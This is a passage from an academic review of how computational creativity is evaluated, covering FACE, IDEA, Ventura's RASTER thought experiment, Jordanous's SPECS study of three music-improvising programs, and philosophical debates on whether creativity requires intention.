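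The engineer can therefore raise the agent's rank by changing a few words of the request. Filling all four slots took a research project in 2012, but an agent can now do it on demand, so counting slots no longer distinguishes systems very well. The bar is also harder to place. If developers trained the model on people's ratings of code, the weight it gives to memory use may come from those raters, and the notation has no mark for a standard that a system learned from thousands of people.

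### IDEA: stages of development and effects on an audience

FACE records what a program did but not whether it matters. Colton and colleagues address that with a second model, IDEA, named after an iterative cycle of development, execution and appreciation. IDEA deals with impact instead of value, because there is no agreed measure of success for a program that invents its own standards.

The first half of IDEA compares what the program creates with what already exists. Let α be all the relevant knowledge in the world, β the part of α that the program received, either from its programmer or while running, and κ what the program produced. A function *d* measures the distance between any two creative acts, taking account of both their processes and their results. Below a lower threshold *l*, two acts are too similar for the later one to count as new. Above an upper threshold *u*, they are too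 different for anyone to compare them. This gives six stages:

| Stage | What the program produces |
|---|---|
| Developmental | Everything in κ is at distance 0 from something in β |
| Fine-tuned | Everything in κ is closer than *l* to something in β |
| Re-invention | Something in κ is closer than *l* to a known item outside β |
| Discovery | Something in κ is at least *l* from everything in α, but closer than *u* to some of it |
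| Disruption | Something in κ is at least *u* from everything in α |
| Disorientation | Everything in κ is at least *u* from everything in α |

Suppose *l* is 0.2 and *u* is 0.8, and a programmer gives a poetry program fifty sonnets. If each of its poems is within 0.1 of one of the fifty, the program is at the fine-tuned stage. If it writes a poem within 0.1 of a published sonnet it never received, it has reached re-invention. A poem 0.5 away from the nearest known poem is a discovery, and one 0.9 away is a disruption. If all its poems are that far from known poems, readers have no context for judging any of them.

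Colton and colleagues expect a program to have much impact only at the discovery and disruption stages. In their view, HR reached discovery but AM never did. Their definitions are precise, but using them requires a complete record of existing knowledge and a distance function, which they assume but don't supply. A program also needs only one success to reach discovery, so one that printed a million copies of existing poems and one new poem would qualify.

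In the second half of IDEA, each audience member learns everything about the creative act and gives two ratings. Well-being, *wb*, runs from −1 for strong dislike to +1 for strong liking. Cognitive effort, *ce*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how long the person is prepared to spend understanding the act. Audience members don't rate creativity directly, because Colton and colleagues did not want to define creativity by people's opinions of it.

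The table shows their measures for two imaginary audiences. In the divided audience, half the members give a *wb* of +1 and half give −1, and the average effort is 0.8. In the bored audience, everyone gives 0, and the average effort is 0.1.

| Measure | Formula | Divided | Bored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | average of (1 + *wb*)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disgust | average of (1 − *wb*)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
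| Divisiveness | average distance of *wb* from its mean | 1 | 0 |
| Indifference | 1 − average size of *wb*, ignoring sign | 0 | 1 |
| Provocation | average of *ce* | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Acquired taste | (popularity + provocation)/2 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Instant appeal | (1 + popularity − provocation)/2 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Subversion | (disgust + provocation)/2 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Shock | (1 + disgust − provocation)/2 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
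| Opinion forming | (divisiveness + provocation)/2 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Opinion splitting | (1 + divisiveness − provocation)/2 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Triviality | (1 + indifference − provocation)/2 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

Popularity doesn't distinguish these audiences, but divisiveness and opinion forming do, which is a good reason to use several measures. Some of the combined measures are misleading, however. The bored audience scores 0.7 for both shock and instant appeal, although nobody in it felt anything. The formulas give higher scores when effort is low, whatever the reason, so an indifferent audience looks much like one that reacted at once.

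### RASTER, a trivial program that passes

Ventura, in *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, tested the tripod together with Ritchie's criteria by imagining a program that nobody would call creative. The program, RASTER, is supposed to make recognisable black-and-white pictures, and it repeats the following steps:

1. Set every pixel of a 450 × 350 image to black or white at random.
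2. Fetch a random picture from the web and convert it to black and white.
3. Measure the difference between the two.
4. If the difference is below a threshold, print the random image and stop. Otherwise start again.

With a strict enough threshold, RASTER prints only recognisable pictures. Ventura gave it no inspiring set and used recognisability to measure both typicality and value. That leaves only three of Ritchie's 18 criteria with independent content, and RASTER passes all three. By Ventura's account, it also has the three legs of the tripod: the random search is its imagination, the comparison with a web picture is its appreciation, and printing only good images is its skill.

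Ventura concludes that RASTER is definitely not creative and that the combined framework needs something more. One possible addition is variety, which would require a program to meet a large share of all the criteria, including those that don't apply to it. Another is efficiency, measured as the share of what a program generates that it keeps. RASTER would do very badly on efficiency, because the number of possible images has more than 47,000 digits. A variant called iRASTER is much faster because it starts from a set of example pictures and breeds new ones from them. It passes six of the seven criteria that then apply, and Ventura is less sure how to judge it.

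The experiment is weaker evidence against Ritchie than it seems. As the threshold approaches zero, RASTER's image becomes a pixel-for-pixel copy of a picture from the web. It gets a perfect score for avoiding replication only because Ventura leaves the web pictures out of the inspiring set. Ventura's reason is that they don't guide the search, but they do decide which images survive. If an evaluator counted them, RASTER would appear to be copying. IDEA handles the case better. The web pictures reach the program while it runs, so they belong to β, and if *d* mainly compares images, RASTER never gets past the earliest stages.

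The experiment is more damaging to the tripod. In *Stakeholder Groups in Computational Creativity Research and Practice*, Colton, Pease and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism that they never meant the behaviours to be sufficient for creativity. They now list nine, adding learning, intentionality, accountability, innovation, subjectivity and reflection to the original three. Their aim has also become more modest. They argue that people will always disagree about what is creative but agree more readily about what is uncreative, and that software lacking any of the nine behaviours is easy to judge uncreative.

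This is a fair defence of the later list, but it fits the 2008 paper less well. That paper called the behaviours necessary but also said that software perceived to have all three "should be considered creative". Even a necessary condition should exclude the right programs. The tripod excludes AARON, whose pictures look like the work of a competent artist, because AARON can't evaluate them. It doesn't exclude RASTER, because RASTER compares pixels.

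### Behaviour and its description

A defender of the tripod could answer, probably correctly, that nobody who understood RASTER would perceive it as imaginative. But then the verdict depends on how someone describes the program. A person told that RASTER "searches freely through every possible picture and keeps only those that meet its standards" would credit it with all three legs of the tripod, while a person told that it "fills a grid at random until the result matches a photograph" would credit it with none. Both descriptions are accurate. Colton recognized a practical form of this problem when he warned that too much detail might strengthen the impression that a program only follows instructions.

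Bown, in *Empirically Grounding the Evaluation of Creative Systems*, attributes the problem to the order in which Colton worked. Colton first took imagination to be something like inventing scenes, then gave The Painting Fool a module that invents scenes, and then counted the module as imagination. Nobody checked whether inventing scenes is enough to qualify as imagination. Without such a check, Bown says, evaluators can't distinguish skill, appreciation and imagination from "trivial pseudo-versions of themselves". Bown agrees with Colton that evaluators need to look inside programs and that these three qualities matter, but considers the qualities too vague to serve as a test until researchers define them better.

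The Painting Fool's later career shows how hard it can be to separate describing a program from judging it. At a 2013 exhibition in Paris, it painted visitors' portraits in a style that depended on a mood it derived from newspaper articles. It first showed a sketch of the intended portrait, then painted the portrait and printed a critique of how well the result matched the intention. In its worst moods, it sent sitters away and cited a depressing phrase from the news. Colton and colleagues ran no experiment, but they report that people projected creativity onto the program. Those visitors had just read posters on the walls saying that the software displayed intentionality, imagination, skill, appreciation, reflection and learning.

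Framing information adds to the difficulty. Charnley, Pease and Colton, in *On the Notion of Framing in Computational Creativity*, want programs to explain their motivation, intentions and methods, as artists do in interviews. Their model is Michael Craig-Martin's *An Oak Tree*, a glass of water on a shelf that depends on an accompanying text, in which the artist claims to have turned the glass of water into a tree. They add that framing need not be accurate, and suggest attaching a story generator to supply it. *Framing In Computational Creativity* (Cook, Colton and colleagues, 2019) likewise defines framing as a narrative context for a program's actions and motivations. Invented framing may well improve the artwork, but a judge can't use it as evidence of how the program behaved. Ventura pointed out that if perception is what counts, a program might do better by promoting itself than by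 acquiring the qualities it promotes.

The later work on FACE contains a partial remedy. Colton and colleagues draw diagrams of successive versions of a program and use the bars to show which jobs have passed from people to software. In one version of an evolutionary art program, the programmer likes symmetry and picks the most symmetrical image. In the next, the programmer writes code that measures symmetry, and the software picks the image. In a later version, the software invents its own measure and uses it to choose. Anyone with access to the code can check these claims, but not the claim that a program is "imaginative".

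But a program can get credit for an ability it never uses. One version of The Painting Fool made collages from news stories, and Colton and colleagues credited it with generating an aesthetic, namely that the collage should illustrate the story, though they note that the program never applied this aesthetic to its collages. A stricter evaluator would credit a program with appreciation only if switching off its judgment changed which works it kept.

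## Breaking creativity into components and testing each one

Bown criticized the tripod because Colton gave a program "imagination" without first checking what would count as imagination. Jordanous built an evaluation procedure that starts with that question. The doctoral thesis *Evaluating computational creativity* (Jordanous, 2012) surveyed papers on 75 creative programs and found that researchers had evaluated only 35 per cent of the programs for creativity. They had tested the rest only for quality of performance.

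The thesis proposes SPECS, the Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems, which has three steps:

1. Define creativity, first in general and then for the program's own field, where some aspects will matter more than others.
2. Turn the definition into separate standards that someone can test.
3. Test the program against each standard and report the results, giving most attention to the aspects that matter most in that field.

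In mathematics, for example, finding a correct solution matters more than it does in improvised music, so an evaluator would give it more weight.

SPECS lets researchers choose both the definition of creativity and the tests. Someone who thinks creativity consists of skill, appreciation and imagination can use the tripod in step 1, and can take measurements in step 3 instead of asking judges. Researchers must state their choices so that others can repeat or criticise the evaluation, but they don't have to combine the results into one score. This freedom to choose makes SPECS compatible with most views of creativity, but two researchers can follow it correctly and reach opposite verdicts on the same program.

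### Fourteen components from the language of research

Jordanous recommends a ready-made definition for step 1, based on how academics write about creativity. Jordanous and Keller (2016), in *Modelling Creativity*, describe how they derived it. They collected 30 papers on the nature of creativity, published between 1950 and 2009, and 60 papers on other subjects from the same disciplines and years. They then looked for words that were unusually common in the creativity papers, using the log-likelihood ratio:

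LLR = 2 Σ *o*ᵢ ln(*o*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

Here *o*ᵢ is how often a word occurs in collection *i*, and *e*ᵢ is how often it would occur if it were equally common in both. The creativity papers contain about 300,000 words and the others about 700,000. If a word occurs 50 times in each collection, the expected counts are 30 and 70, and the ratio is 17.4. Jordanous and Keller kept words with a ratio of at least 10.83, which chance alone would produce about once in a thousand times. After they removed rare words and stray names, 694 words remained, with "thinking", "process" and "innovation" at the top.

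Software then grouped words that people use in similar grammatical settings, such as "concept" and "idea". Jordanous sorted these groups by hand into 14 components. The review *Computational Creativity and Music Generation Systems* links four of them to Rhodes's perspectives: value to the product, progression to the process, general intellect to the person, and social interaction to the environment. The table also links the other ten components to these perspectives, based on the components' definitions.

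| Component | What it covers | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Active involvement and persistence | Taking part, and continuing through difficulties | Process |
| Dealing with uncertainty | Coping with missing or conflicting information | Process |
| Domain competence | Knowledge and skill in the field | Producer |
| General intellect | Intelligence and mental flexibility | Producer |
| Generation of results | Working towards a goal and producing something | Product, intention |
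| Independence and freedom | Control over one's own decisions | Process |
| Intention and emotional involvement | Wanting to do the task and investing feeling in it | Intention |
| Originality | New or surprising results or methods | Product, process |
| Progression and development | Moving forward during the work | Process |
| Social interaction and communication | Exchanging influence and feedback with others | Environment |
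| Spontaneity and subconscious processing | Reacting quickly, without full conscious control | Process |
| Thinking and evaluation | Weighing options and choosing the best | Self-assessment |
| Value | A contribution that others appreciate | Product |
| Variety, divergence and experimentation | Trying many different ideas | Process |

The words were selected statistically, but a person decided how many components they formed, which was 14. Word counts also show which topics researchers discuss, not what they conclude about them. A paper arguing that intelligence has little to do with creativity raises the score of "intelligence" as much as a paper arguing the opposite. With only 30 papers, a few can strongly affect the results, which is probably why "program" and "agent" were among the top 20 words.

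Jordanous and Keller don't claim that the components are necessary and sufficient for creativity. They point out that some components conflict with each other, such as working independently and relying on other people's feedback. The list is therefore more convincing as a reminder of what to examine than as a definition.

### Three programs that improvise music

Jordanous tried out SPECS on three programs:

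- GenJam, by Al Biles, plays jazz. It builds solos from short phrases, listens to a human partner and develops what it hears into a reply.
- Voyager, by George Lewis, plays free improvisation with 64 software players. It forms a new group of them every five to seven seconds, and each group may imitate, oppose or ignore the human musicians.
- GAmprovising, Jordanous's own program, breeds a population of improvisers that choose notes at random within limits. A listener rates samples of their playing, and the best improvisers seed the next generation.

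To set the weights, Jordanous asked 34 people, nearly all of them musicians, what creativity means in improvisation, and matched each comment to a component. A component's weight is its positive mentions minus its negative ones, as a share of the total. Domain competence had 43 positive mentions, but also 6 negative ones because some people thought that relying on it too much harms creativity. Its weight is therefore 37 out of 295, or 12.5 per cent.

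Six other improvisers, who had also studied or worked in programming, acted as judges. Each judge spent half an hour reading about and listening to each of two programs, then rated it from 0 to 10 on every component. Jordanous gave GAmprovising an invented author so that the judges wouldn't know whose it was. The table shows the average of three judges' ratings for each program.

| Component | Weight (%) | GAmprovising | GenJam | Voyager |
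|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 14.9 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| Intention and emotion | 13.9 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Domain competence | 12.5 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| Active involvement | 7.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Variety | 7.1 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Uncertainty | 6.4 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Originality | 5.8 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Independence | 5.4 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| Progression | 5.4 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
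| Spontaneity | 5.4 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Thinking and evaluation | 5.1 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Value | 5.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Generation of results | 3.7 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| General intellect | 1.4 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| **Plain average** | | 3.6 | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| **Weighted average** | | 3.4 | 7.1 | 4.6 |

GenJam came first on 13 of the 14 components. The separate scores are more useful to a developer than the ranking. Voyager's 1.0 for progression, for example, reflects the judges' complaint that it regrouped every few seconds without a larger plan. Lewis could work on that, but he couldn't tell what to fix from an overall score of 4.3.

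Originality and value, the two properties in the standard definition of creativity, together account for only 11 per cent of the total weight. But the musicians were describing human improvisation, in which playing with other people is much of the point. A similar survey of poets might produce very different weights.

### Disagreements and weights

The judges disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. All three judges' ratings fell within two points of each other in only six of the 42 combinations of program and component. For originality, the judges gave Voyager 1, 2 and 7.

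The separate scores sometimes help explain why judges disagreed. One judge of GAmprovising said that its individual improvisers could not progress but that the system could, while the other two considered the system as a whole. They could settle this by agreeing on whether to evaluate the improvisers or the system. The disagreement over Voyager's originality seems to have been about the style of music. One judge said "all it can do is anything". Breaking creativity into components doesn't help much here, because the judges disagreed about the component itself.

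A judge's component ratings can also conflict with the judge's overall verdict. Three judges each compared two of these programs directly, and two chose the program they had rated higher on the components. The third gave GenJam a slightly higher average than GAmprovising, 6.2 against 6.0, but called GAmprovising more creative because it had a lot of freedom. Yet this judge had given GAmprovising 3 for independence and freedom, and GenJam 4. Perhaps the judge had a different kind of freedom in mind, or the ratings left out something that mattered to the overall impression.

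GenJam would come first under almost any weighting, but second place depends on the weights. If an evaluator considers only originality and value and weights them equally, Voyager beats GAmprovising by 4.8 to 4.2. If originality counts double, GAmprovising wins by 4.7 to 4.3. SPECS requires evaluators to state their weights, which is better than hiding them, but it can't show which weights are right. Counting mentions is a weak way to choose them, since people may not mention what they take for granted. Jordanous also asked the musicians about ten groups of related words, such as "intelligence" and "skills", before asking about creativity, and acknowledged that this could have influenced their answers.

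The study originally included a fourth program, Impro-Visor, which three of the judges rated. Jordanous later discovered that a human musician had produced the sample music, with occasional advice from the software, and withdrew the results. The judges had therefore rated all 14 components based partly on music the program hadn't generated, and the detail of their ratings couldn't correct that error.

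### Comparing the evaluation methods

Jordanous also evaluated the three programs with Ritchie's criteria, the tripod, FACE and a survey that asked people how creative each program was. Some participants asked for a definition of creativity first, and some admitted that they had rated quality instead. Jordanous and Keller report general agreement between the methods on the most and least creative programs.

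Jordanous (2014), in *Stepping Back to Progress Forwards*, then compared the methods themselves, using five standards drawn from research on good evaluation:

- **Correctness:** how accurately and fully the findings reflect the program's creativity.
- **Usefulness:** how much they help someone understand or improve the program.
- **Faithfulness:** how well the method captures creativity, as opposed to something else.
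- **Usability:** how easily a researcher can apply the method.
- **Generality:** how many kinds of creative program it suits.

Biles assessed all five methods, and Lewis assessed SPECS and the tripod. Bob Keller, who worked on Impro-Visor, commented on each method and ranked them (he is not Bill Keller, the linguist who worked on the components). Jordanous hid the methods' names and collected opinions on correctness and usefulness before explaining how each method worked. Where the table gives two answers, Biles and Lewis differed.

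| Method | Correct | Useful | Faithful | Usable | General | Biles's rank | Keller's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECS with 14 components | Quite | Extremely | Extremely / neutral | Quite / doubtful | Disagreed | 1 | 2 |
| Tripod | Completely / quite | Extremely | Disagreed | Very | Disagreed | 2 | 5 |
| Ritchie's criteria | Quite | Quite | Quite | Neutral | Neutral | 3 | 1 |
| Opinion survey | Neutral | Nothing new | Quite | Quite | Quite | 4 | 4 |
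| FACE | Completely | Neutral | Neutral | Quite | Neutral | 5 | 3 |

Both men ranked SPECS well, but the tripod did at least as well on correctness and usefulness, using three qualities instead of 14. Jordanous's own analysis favours SPECS because the tripod leaves out social interaction and intention, which the musicians considered very important. That is a good reason to prefer SPECS for improvisation if one accepts how the musicians weighted the qualities.

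The comparison is too small to decide between the methods, as Jordanous acknowledges, and Jordanous designed one of them. The low marks for the opinion survey are still informative. Biles had performed with GenJam for years and already knew what audiences thought of it, so he learned nothing from another set of overall opinions.

### Components in machine-learning systems

*Operationalizing Essential Characteristics of Creativity in a Computational System for Music Composition* (Bodily and Ventura, 2024) used SPECS to evaluate Pop*, a songwriting program. It replaced the 14 components with seven characteristics: generation, knowledge representation, intentionality, aesthetic, domain knowledge, autonomy and self-evaluation. Pop* searched Twitter for emotional posts on themes such as "being in love", picked one at random and took its two strongest topics as the intention for a song. The program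 then selected songs on similar topics, trained simple statistical models on them, wrote up to ten candidates and kept the highest-scoring one.

125 people each heard two songs, read a description of the process and answered questions on a five-point scale. Overall creativity averaged 3.38, just above internal knowledge of music (3.29), novelty (3.28) and autonomy (3.26), and well above having an aesthetic (2.77) and self-evaluation (2.73). Bodily and Ventura suggest that creativity is more than the sum of its characteristics. They think it possible, but less likely, that they chose the wrong characteristics.

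The differences at the top are too small to support much of a theory. People may also apply a looser standard to "creative" than to "good at self-evaluation". Of the 125 people, 77 knew the designers, and they rated the program's creativity at 3.56, compared with 3.08 from the others.

The survey measured whether people believed Pop* had each characteristic, not whether it did. For example, Pop* evaluates its own songs, but the published scoring formula adds the distance between the lyrics' topics and the intended topics, so a song further from its intended topics would score higher. This may be a misprint. But the formula also adds the average number of different pitches in four bars, which will usually be much larger than the other terms, so pitch variety probably decided which song Pop* kept. One respondent noticed that the songs often differed from the stated intention, but finding out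 why would require examining the scoring.

Tests of language models can fail in a similar way. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible and scores the distances between their meanings. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, object that the task measures novelty but not whether an answer is appropriate. In their tests, current language models scored lower than two baselines with no creative ability. An evaluator who used this task as the originality test in step 3 of SPECS would rank those baselines above every model.

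## The case that creativity requires intention

The musicians Jordanous surveyed ranked intention and emotional involvement second among the 14 components of creativity. An evaluator who uses those components can still rate a program without intentions highly if it does well on the rest. Several philosophers reject this because they hold that nothing made without intention is creative.

The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines someone who knocks over a set of paints while walking through a studio. The paints spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original picture. Gaut says this person has not been creative, because the result was pure luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) mentions similar cases from nature, including an intricate snowflake, a distinctive sunset and a new pattern of dunes in a desert. All of them are new and worth looking at, but few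 people would call them creative.

### Praise and responsibility

The main argument that Paul and Stokes give for requiring an agent has three premises:

1. "Creative" is a term of praise.
2. People deserve praise only for what they are responsible for.
3. People are responsible for a product only if it came from their own agency and not by accident.

It follows that a product is creative only if it is the non-accidental result of someone's agency.

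The first premise is too broad, because people praise sunsets as beautiful without holding anyone responsible. The argument works only if "creative" praises the maker, even when applied to an object. Paul and Stokes accept this and read "this painting is creative" as short for "this painting resulted from a creative process". If they are right, the judges in a blind test of poems assume something about how the poems were written, even if they don't notice. Amabile, the psychologist behind the consensual assessment technique, takes the opposite view, that "judges of creativity shouldn't need to know where a product came from."

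Paul and Stokes add three arguments, none of which they consider conclusive alone. First, people defend judgments of creativity by describing how the work came about. If Maggie calls Jackson Pollock's *White Light* creative and a friend asks why, she will probably describe how Pollock dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor, and what he was trying to express. Second, "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it" sounds like a misuse of the word "creative". Third, Paul and Stokes imagine one world where artworks and tools simply appear when needed, and another where the inhabitants produce them by instinct, as easily as people breathe. They think neither world would contain any creativity.

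Maggie's answer shows that people treat process as a reason for calling a painting creative, but it does not show that creativity requires it. The sentence about *Guernica* sounds odd partly because people know that Picasso painted it. Anyone who believes that instinctive makers could be creative will disagree about the second imaginary world. The arguments are fairly good evidence of how people judge human artists, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of makers.

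The philosophers also disagree about how much agency to require. Dustin Stokes requires the least, only that the product result non-accidentally from intentional action, which may be purely mental. Gaut requires "flair", which means the maker must act with a purpose, understand the field, judge when its rules apply, and evaluate the work along the way, knowing when to change course or stop. The painter in Colton's example who dabbed on random colours would probably pass Stokes's test but would have trouble with Gaut's. AARON would also have trouble with Gaut's test, because it could not evaluate its own pictures.

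There is also a limit to how much a creator can intend. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner argues that creativity needs spontaneity, meaning some independence from deliberate control and from what the maker already knows. A poet who foresaw every word of a poem at the start would have nothing left to create. Gaut agrees that nobody creates by following an exact plan. Xie considers intention and spontaneity complementary, because an intention can start the work while the process runs partly without one. This seems right, since a poet can intend to write about sleep without intending to compare it to knitting. But it leaves a fairly weak requirement for intention, which is easier for a machine to meet.

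### A definition from psychology

Psychologists have also proposed defining creativity by its process, without relying on praise. In *The Process Definition of Creativity* (2024), Green, Beaty, Kenett and Kaufman define it as "internal attention constrained by a generative goal". The definition has three criteria:

- Attention is directed inwards, to mental representations.
- The goal constrains what attention does, such as searching for ideas or manipulating them.
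- The goal is generative, which means that the person does not already hold the result precisely in memory.

Recalling a phone number fails the third criterion because the number is already in memory. Daydreaming fails the second if no goal constrains it. Knocking over the paints fails all three.

Unlike the standard definition, this one requires neither novelty nor value, and the person need not succeed. Someone who spends an afternoon trying to invent an ending for a story and gives up has been engaged in creativity the whole time, even though the afternoon produced nothing creative by the standard definition. Green and colleagues call the attribute "creative-ness" and ask researchers to say whether they are studying the attribute or the process. That would resolve some of the disagreement between Ritchie and Colton, since a test of finished poems can measure creative-ness without showing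 what process produced them.

Applying the definition to software is harder. Language models contain components called "attention", but the name refers to a calculation that gives different weights to earlier tokens, so it doesn't show that models meet the first criterion. Researchers have found evidence that some models plan ahead, which is relevant to the second. The definition doesn't specify whether anything inside a model counts as a mental representation.

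### DARCI and intentions that viewers can recognise

Engineers need a version of intention that they can build and test, and Ventura (2019) offers one in *Autonomous Intentionality in Computationally Creative Systems*. A program shows intention if it produces its output because it has a goal. In visual art, the usual goal is to convey an idea, and the program fulfils its intention when viewers understand that idea from the picture.

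Ventura chose to work on intention partly because of surveys of programmers, academics and Reddit users, in which the people who most doubted that computers could be creative named autonomy and intentionality as the top requirements for creativity. In a related experiment, people used what they thought was an analogy-making program, but a hidden person was writing the analogies. The more sophisticated the interaction, the more credit they gave to the "program" and the less to its programmer.

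Ventura's example system is DARCI, which makes pictures to express a given concept. For "war", it works as follows:

1. It looks up related words in a network built from volunteers' word associations and the text of Wikipedia. It finds nouns such as "soldier" and "battle", and adjectives such as "bloody" and "lonely".
2. It combines simple icons for the nouns into a collage.
3. It breeds lists of image filters, applies them to the collage and favours the lists that score best.

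The score is λ*A* + (1 − λ)*S*. *A* measures how well the picture fits the adjective, as measured by neural networks trained on pictures that people had labelled. *S* measures how much the picture still resembles the collage, and λ sets the balance between *A* and *S*. If λ is 0.5, a picture that looks very bloody (*A* = 0.9) but has lost most of the soldiers (*S* = 0.2) scores 0.55. A less bloody picture with recognisable soldiers (*A* = 0.7, *S* = 0.6) scores higher, at 0.65.

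Ventura proposes asking viewers what a picture makes them think of, and checking whether pictures of related concepts resemble each other, so that "scary" and "creepy" are harder to tell apart than "cold" and "happy". These two kinds of test can conflict. DARCI's pictures for "warm" and "cold" may look similar because the two words are close together in its word statistics. Ventura reasonably takes this as a sign that DARCI is faithful to what it learned, but a viewer who can't tell warm from cold has not understood the intended idea.

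Successful communication isn't enough to show intention either. A printed stop sign reliably conveys its idea, but the only intention involved is its designers'. DARCI differs from the sign because it compares candidate pictures with a concept and selects accordingly. An evaluator can check this by changing the concept and seeing whether the selection changes to match.

But a person normally supplies the concept. Ventura grants that a program would be more autonomous if it chose what to express, and describes a step in that direction. Given the *Mona Lisa*, DARCI labeled it "gloomy" and "dreamy", linked it to a stored picture of a poncho, and made a new picture, which it titled *Overdress*. Nobody told DARCI to make a picture about ponchos, but it is less clear that it had any reason of its own to do so.

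### Goals that matter to the system itself

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, illustrate the difficulty with an imagined interview in which The Painting Fool, a painting program, must answer truthfully. Asked why it painted a portrait the way it did, it could say that a newspaper article had set its mood. It was reading the newspaper because its programmer told it to. The programmer wanted it to have an interesting backstory so that it would appear more creative. After four questions, the program has given no goal except the programmer's.

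They conclude that a system is an intentional agent in its own right only if its goals matter to the system itself. Their model is the living organism, which must keep acting to stay alive. Food and poison are good and bad for a bacterium whatever anyone else thinks. From earlier work by Froese and Ziemke, they take two conditions that an artificial agent would have to meet:

- **Constitutive autonomy:** the system produces and maintains its own identity, as a cell keeps rebuilding itself, and could fail to do so.
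- **Adaptivity:** the system can detect that it is moving towards the limits of what it can survive, and can act to move away from them.

An agent like this will sometimes face a new threat, or a familiar one in a new way. If its response is new and keeps it in existence, Guckelsberger and colleagues call this "adaptive creativity". The response is valuable to the agent itself, so its value doesn't depend on a human judge. They accept that creativity in this sense may exist in every living thing.

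Some apparently creative robots lack intentions of their own. Shimon, which improvises on the marimba with a human pianist, was given its goals by its designers. The robots in a project called Curious Whispers come closer, since they listen for tunes that are neither too familiar nor too strange and make their own when they hear nothing interesting. But it is unclear how an interesting tune helps a robot survive. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest replacing curiosity with "empowerment", a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what it later senses. An agent that loses this influence can no longer protect itself.

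Their account gives a definite answer to the charge that the goals belong to the programmer, but it leaves a large gap between staying alive and writing a sonnet, as they acknowledge. Artists sometimes damage their health for their work, so even in people a creative goal need not serve survival. Anyone who wants to be able to switch such a system off also has good reason not to build it, because it would have a stake in its own continued existence.

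### Ten requirements, applied to an AI agent

In *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, the design researcher Zeng (2026) drops the requirement that goals originate in the system, so someone else may assign them. Zeng defines a machine's intention operationally, as goal-directed action that takes place in an environment, within a chosen scope, and is sensitive to its consequences. This definition does not require consciousness. On this basis, Zeng lists ten requirements that a creative machine can meet to varying degrees.

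Suppose a museum asks a language-model agent to get more people to finish its online quiz. The agent can read the visit logs, edit the quiz and check the results. It proceeds like this:

1. It finds that most people give up at question four, and shortens the question.
2. The next day's figures show no improvement.
3. It checks where people are when they give up, and finds that most are on the museum's own wifi. They are taking the quiz as they walk round, and question four is about an object two floors away.
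4. It turns the quiz into a trail that follows the floor plan, and more people finish.

| Requirement | What it means | The museum's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment representation | Keeps track of the relevant objects, people and constraints | Partly: it has the logs and floor plan, but knows visitors only as log entries |
| 2. Scoped perception | Attends to a limited part, which it can change | Yes: it starts with question four |
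| 3. Conflict identification | Finds what is wrong without being told | Partly: the museum named the problem, and the agent found the cause |
| 4. Intervention | Changes the environment | Yes: it edits the live quiz |
| 5. Consequence observation | Checks what the change did | Yes: it reads the next day's figures |
| 6. Knowledge update | Revises what it knows as a result | Partly: it notes the failed edit, but may not keep the lesson for other tasks |
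| 7. Rescoping | Changes what it treats as relevant | Yes: it moves from the wording to the visitors' route |
| 8. Local-to-global unfolding | Builds a larger structure through small steps | Partly: a failed edit led to the trail, which it then made in one go |
| 9. Value-based scoping | Lets ethical, social and legal concerns shape the work | Not shown: it may have ignored visitors who can't use stairs |
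| 10. Human–AI co-living | Supports people's agency, trust and cooperation | Not shown: completion figures can't reveal this |

The seventh requirement matters most because Zeng considers rescoping the main difference between creativity and routine optimisation. If a curator had told the agent to look at the wifi data, the finished quiz could have been identical, but the agent would have lost its best claim to creativity. An evaluator therefore needs a record of who suggested what. Zeng's general verdict on such agents is less favourable than the table, because prompts often define the problem and people often supply the new scope.

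The verdicts in the table are judgment calls, because Zeng leaves measurement to later work. The last two requirements also seem out of place. Zeng includes them because a creative machine changes people's surroundings, so ethics should guide it from the start. That is a good reason to want them in an agent. But Zeng calls all ten requirements necessary, which would mean a machine that devised a brilliant new fraud was not genuinely creative. People speak of creative accounting and creative murders, and most philosophers who discuss such cases adjust the definition of value to include them.

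### Objections and replies

Evolution produced eyes and wings without intending anything. Currie and Turner (2022), in *Creativity Without Agency*, accept that evolution is not an agent but argue that it shares many characteristics with creative processes, and that little is lost by separating creativity from praiseworthiness. Duede and Friedman make a related case about scientific discovery. Gaut would reply that a tree, however elegant its canopy, has no desires or beliefs and so isn't acting, let alone acting creatively. Ordinary speech doesn't settle the dispute. Paul and Stokes think calling a sunset creative is close to nonsense, yet they cite Rudolf Arnheim, who calls a tree's branches creative.

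Human artists cause more trouble for the requirement. They often start without a clear idea of what they are making and can't explain afterwards how they made it. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan compares a songwriter such as Neil Young to a guitar tuned to an open chord. When someone strums it, the notes harmonise, which is neither an accident nor something the guitar intended. Experience and genes have tuned Young, much as training tunes a neural network. The argument from praise leaves out this possibility because it treats everything unintended as luck. A defender can answer that Young at least intended to write a song. But if such a loose intention is enough for Young, it is hard to justify requiring more of a machine.

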